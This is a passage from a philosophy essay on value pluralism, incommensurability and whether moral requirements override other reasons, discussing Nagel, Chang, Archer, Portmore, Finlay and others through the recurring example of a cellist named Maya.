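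These answers fit together fairly well. People's dependence on one another helps explain which constraints there are, their claims explain who is wronged, and the weight of a claim determines what can defeat it. Pluralists can also hold that only some kinds of reason can defeat a constraint. Perhaps no amount of beauty would justify killing the old man, but saving a hundred lives might.

### Choosing without a common unit

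If weight matters, people have to compare things as different as an arm and a sonata. Nagel described the problem as a mismatch between "the fragmentation of value and the singleness of decision". A person responds to many kinds of value but can do only one thing. In what Nagel called a practical conflict, someone may know all the relevant facts and still be unable to combine the considerations into one judgment. She can't call them evenly balanced either, because that would require them to be comparable. A doctor who hesitates between surgery and chemotherapy because she does not know which will work better has a more ordinary difficulty, and more evidence would help her.

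In the worst cases, a person has decisive reasons for each of two incompatible acts. Whichever she chooses, she acts against reasons that she cannot claim were outweighed.

Nagel doubted that an absolute ranking of values could help. Even if one value usually takes priority over another, a large amount of the second will outweigh a small amount of the first. If promises always came before music, Maya would have to miss the first performance of the rediscovered suite to return a library book on the day she had promised. Nagel distinguished five sources of value: specific obligations, general rights, utility, the worth of achievements such as art and science, and a person's commitment to her own projects. Like Aristotle, he thought people must often rely on judgment in particular cases, because no general system of priorities would cover them all.

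A monist, who believes in a single basic value, can object that this leaves choices unexplained. If Maya should return the book on an ordinary Thursday but not on the night of the concert, something must make the difference. Appealing to good judgment explains how she might find out what to do, but not what makes her judgment correct. Without such an explanation, it is hard to tell good judgment from a mere preference for going to the concert. The monist can simply say that one choice produces more happiness, or more of whatever the basic value is.

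Chang offers pluralists a way to explain such choices without a common unit. Suppose a philosophy department must choose between Aye, who is very original but knows little history, and Bea, who is unoriginal but knows slightly more history. It should choose Aye. Originality and historical sensitivity are different, but both are parts of philosophical talent, and Aye has more of that overall. Chang thinks moral conflicts can work the same way. If a marathon runner in the lead sees a stranger drowning, she should stop, even if winning would be much better for her. A more comprehensive value includes both saving a life and winning a race, and it explains why the life matters more here. People seldom notice these values because most have no names.

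Chang argues that the competing values cannot settle the matter alone, because their relative weight changes with the circumstances. Teaching ability counts for more at a teaching college than at a research university. A gift of fifty dollars could save two children or buy a delicious meal of duck, and Chang suggests that the balance between these may differ for someone recovering from a painful illness on hospital food. Something further must determine why a circumstance matters as it does, and she thinks this is the comprehensive value.

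Chang's proposal is still pluralist, because different conflicts may involve different comprehensive values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Henry Richardson with distinguishing strong commensurability, where one common value ranks the options in every conflict, from weak commensurability, where each conflict has some value that ranks its options. Chang's view looks like a version of weak commensurability.

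The runner case is less convincing than the appointment case. In the appointment case, philosophers already have a concept of philosophical talent and can argue about what it includes. If we can discover what the runner case's nameless value favours only by first deciding that the runner should stop, the value adds nothing to the decision. Chang could reply that people who disagree about how much winning matters must be disagreeing about something. But they may simply disagree about what the runner has most reason to do.

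The monist's explanation has a similar weakness. Nobody can measure happiness precisely enough to show that it settles the choice between the library book and the concert, and a monist who infers the amounts of happiness from the choice has the same problem as Chang. The monist must also stop explaining somewhere, since on this view happiness matters for no further reason. Pluralists stop at several values instead of one, which is less simple but may be more accurate.

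In her thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, Chang (1997) denied that things of value are ever incomparable. This might seem to threaten the argument from pluralism to constraints, which has as a premise that no ranking covers all good lives. But she also argued that there are more ways to compare things than people suppose. Two lives may be what she calls "on a par", so that neither is better and yet they are not exactly equal. If Maya's life in music and a nurse's life are on a par, we can compare them without calling either one second best.

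### Can someone have good reason to do wrong?

Archer's *Moral Rationalism without Overridingness* separates two views that people may have in mind when they ask whether morality comes first. Moral rationalism is the view that if someone is morally required to do something, she has most reason to do it. Overridingness, in Archer's stricter sense, is the view that moral reasons defeat all other reasons when they conflict. Scheffler used "overridingness" for a claim about what it can be rational to do, which Archer would classify as a version of moral rationalism.

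Archer supports rationalism with an argument about blame. Suppose he passes a lost child on his way to a job interview. It would be odd to blame him for going to the interview while conceding that he had most reason to go. So if failing to help the child would be blameworthy, he must have had most reason to help.

Archer prefers to explain rationalism by the idea that an act cannot be morally required unless the person has most reason to do it, though rationalism might instead be true because moral reasons always outweigh other reasons. Suppose the food bank could use Maya's help tonight, but all things considered she has more reason to play. On Archer's explanation, she has no obligation to go, and rationalism can be true even if her moral reasons were not the stronger ones.

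In *Morality and Practical Reasons*, Portmore distinguishes the morally best life from the life there is most reason to lead. Some effective altruists recommend becoming an investment banker in New York, living on about $35,000 a year and giving away the rest. Portmore grants for the sake of argument that this is the morally best life, but he doubts it is the best choice overall for someone who could instead teach, travel and raise a family.

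He adds that people are not obligated to do everything they ought to do. He ought to send his mother flowers on Mother's Day, because they would please her and hardly inconvenience him, but he is obligated only to send a card. She could rightly demand the card and blame him if he forgot it.

Schafer, in *The Modesty of the Moral Point of View*, argues that limits on the weight of moral reasons may be part of morality itself. On this view, nonmoral reasons help determine what is morally required. This would partly answer Grigore's complaint that Wolf gave no moral justification for the permission not to be a saint. The beauty of the music is not a moral reason, but under a sound morality it could still affect what Maya is morally required to do.

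Letting nonmoral reasons do this is risky. If a gangster had most reason to kill a rival, Archer's explanation would imply that the gangster had no moral obligation to refrain. To avoid this implication, Archer must hold that the gangster has stronger reasons not to kill, whatever the gangster cares about.

The British philosopher Philippa Foot once doubted that everyone has reason to be moral. As Voorhoeve recounts, she first argued that everyone has reason to cultivate at least courage, temperance and wisdom, because these are useful whatever a person wants. Later she compared morality with etiquette. Someone can know what etiquette requires yet have no reason to comply, and she thought the same might be true of moral rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) notes that she revised her position on this question over her career.

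Foot's doubt applies to constraints as much as to demanding duties, since a man who cares about nobody may have no more reason to spare a life than to save one. Her doubt is therefore not open to Scheffler's complaint that many attacks on overridingness assume a stringent morality. Scheffler's (1992) other criticism seems more apt. Many of these attacks draw on Hume's view that moral motivation comes from desire or sympathy, so they face Kant's objections to that view.

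Philosophers may also disagree because they use "required" in different senses. Hurley points out in *Two Senses of Moral Verdict and Moral Overridingness* that some use it for what there is decisive reason to do from the moral point of view, which leaves open whether a person has decisive reason to do it, all things considered. Others call an act morally required only if a person has decisive reason to do it, all things considered, so that question cannot arise.

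Singer's argument illustrates the difference. In *Practical Ethics* (1979), he made clear that his conclusion concerned only what affluent people ought morally to do. He did not think he had shown that refusing would be irrational. Maya could have accepted his moral conclusion and still asked whether she had most reason to act on it. In a 2014 book with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, he went further and argued that the impartial point of view is also the rational one.

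The American philosopher Dale Dorsey defends demanding moral theories in "Weak Anti-Rationalism and the Demands of Morality" (2012) by denying that people always have decisive reason to do what morality requires. On his view, the complaint that consequentialism is too demanding loses most of its force, because a person may have sufficient reason not to do what it requires.

Dorsey and Portmore could both tell Maya to keep her cello, but Dorsey might add that she does wrong whenever she plays it. If she does, she may owe someone an apology, and others may be entitled to reproach her. Crisp (1996), in *The dualism of practical reason*, would avoid the dispute, since he thinks people have reasons of both self-interest and morality and that it is best not to speak of moral requirements at all. But the old man with the manuscript might still need that language to tell Maya that she may not break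 his arm, not merely that she has a reason not to.

Sarah Stroud thinks there is more to lose by giving up overridingness. In *Moral overridingness and moral theory* (1998), she argued that it would be desirable for morality to be overriding, and that consequentialism's apparent incompatibility with this counts against the theory. A consequentialist could reply that a theory can be true even if it disappoints us, which is fair if the only support for overridingness is that we would like it to be true. But if Archer is right about blame, Stroud has a stronger case. Consequentialism implies that Maya acts wrongly on most of her free evenings, and it is very hard to believe that on every one of those evenings she lacks sufficient reason to play.

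### Caring more about the lawn

Finlay (2007), in *Too Much Morality*, accepts that morality is demanding but denies its authority. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, many people gave a few hundred dollars and thought they had done enough. Finlay points out that they could have sold their houses and given far more, which nearly everyone would call morally better. He argues that what is best is what one ought to do. A driver ought to take I-94 if it is the best road to Chicago, and likewise a homeowner morally ought to sell the house if selling it is morally best.

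Portmore's example of the flowers shows why this need not establish an obligation. Finlay allows for something similar, because he distinguishes what morality requires of people from how much of it others can reasonably expect them to do. Someone who gives a few hundred dollars may deserve no blame from neighbours who gave the same, but Finlay still thinks she has fallen short morally.

He also denies that there is anything people ought to do, all things considered. On his view, "ought" is always relative to some end. Maya morally ought to sell the cello, and if she wants to be a great musician she ought to keep it, but no further "ought" settles the conflict. She can ask only which end matters more to her. The answer depends on what she would care about if she were fully informed.

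According to Finlay, most people care more about a nice house or lawn than about distant misery, and more about their favourite food or team than about some of their own future health. He infers that morality and self-interest both rank fairly low among people's concerns. This seems right about a good deal of charity, but much less plausible about moral constraints. A man who spends $500 on turf instead of sending it to UNICEF would almost certainly not kill a neighbour's child to protect his lawn. Finlay counts everything that general benevolence recommends as something we morally ought to do, which is why he concludes that most of what we morally ought to do matters less to us than our other ends. If morality consisted mainly of bans on killing, assault and fraud, most people would care about it more than about their lawns.

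Finlay's view gives weaker grounds for criticizing the few people who care more about their grass than about the children. He could call it monstrous and morally wrong for such a person to poison the children, but he could not say that the person ought, all things considered, to leave them alone. Someone who believes that other people's claims give everyone reasons to act could say that.

### A thousand free hours

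The claim that morality is overriding covers every moral requirement, so it is false if anyone has good enough reason to break even one. The more a morality requires, the more chances there are to find such a requirement.

Suppose Maya has 1,000 free hours a year, and in each she could do slightly more good at the food bank than by playing her cello. A morality that ranks every act would require her to go to the food bank every time. For that morality to be overriding, its demands would have to outweigh her reasons to play in all 1,000 hours, even when she had a unique chance to play with a great pianist and the food bank needed only one more person to stack shelves. Nagel's objection to absolute rankings applies here, since a small moral gain would have to outweigh any musical one.

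If morality consists of constraints and a duty to help on two evenings a week, it needs to override Maya's reasons to play much less often. It must do so when she could play only by stealing an instrument or abandoning someone who has collapsed, and on the evenings she owes to the food bank. It is unsurprising that music should give way when someone's property or life is at stake. The claim that it should give way to the food bank is less secure. If the great pianist were free only on one of those evenings, a defender of overridingness should say that Maya may swap it for another.

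Small lies and promises need the same treatment. If Maya can save the Bach suite only by telling the old man a harmless lie, then either the lie is permissible or she has good reason to do wrong. Archer's explanation favours the view that the lie is permissible. Allowing such exceptions keeps overridingness plausible, but the thesis would be trivial if people could invent an exception whenever a constraint was inconvenient. The old man's claim not to be injured prevents this, because it does not weaken when Maya wants the manuscript more.

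Constraints that require a great sacrifice remain the hardest to defend as overriding. The player who refuses to sign the false accounts gives up her career, and if the fraud would barely hurt anyone, someone could fairly doubt that she has most reason to refuse. If thousands of people would lose their pensions, most of us would think she made the right choice as well as the moral one. Very few of us would think she chose badly on every free evening she spent practising.
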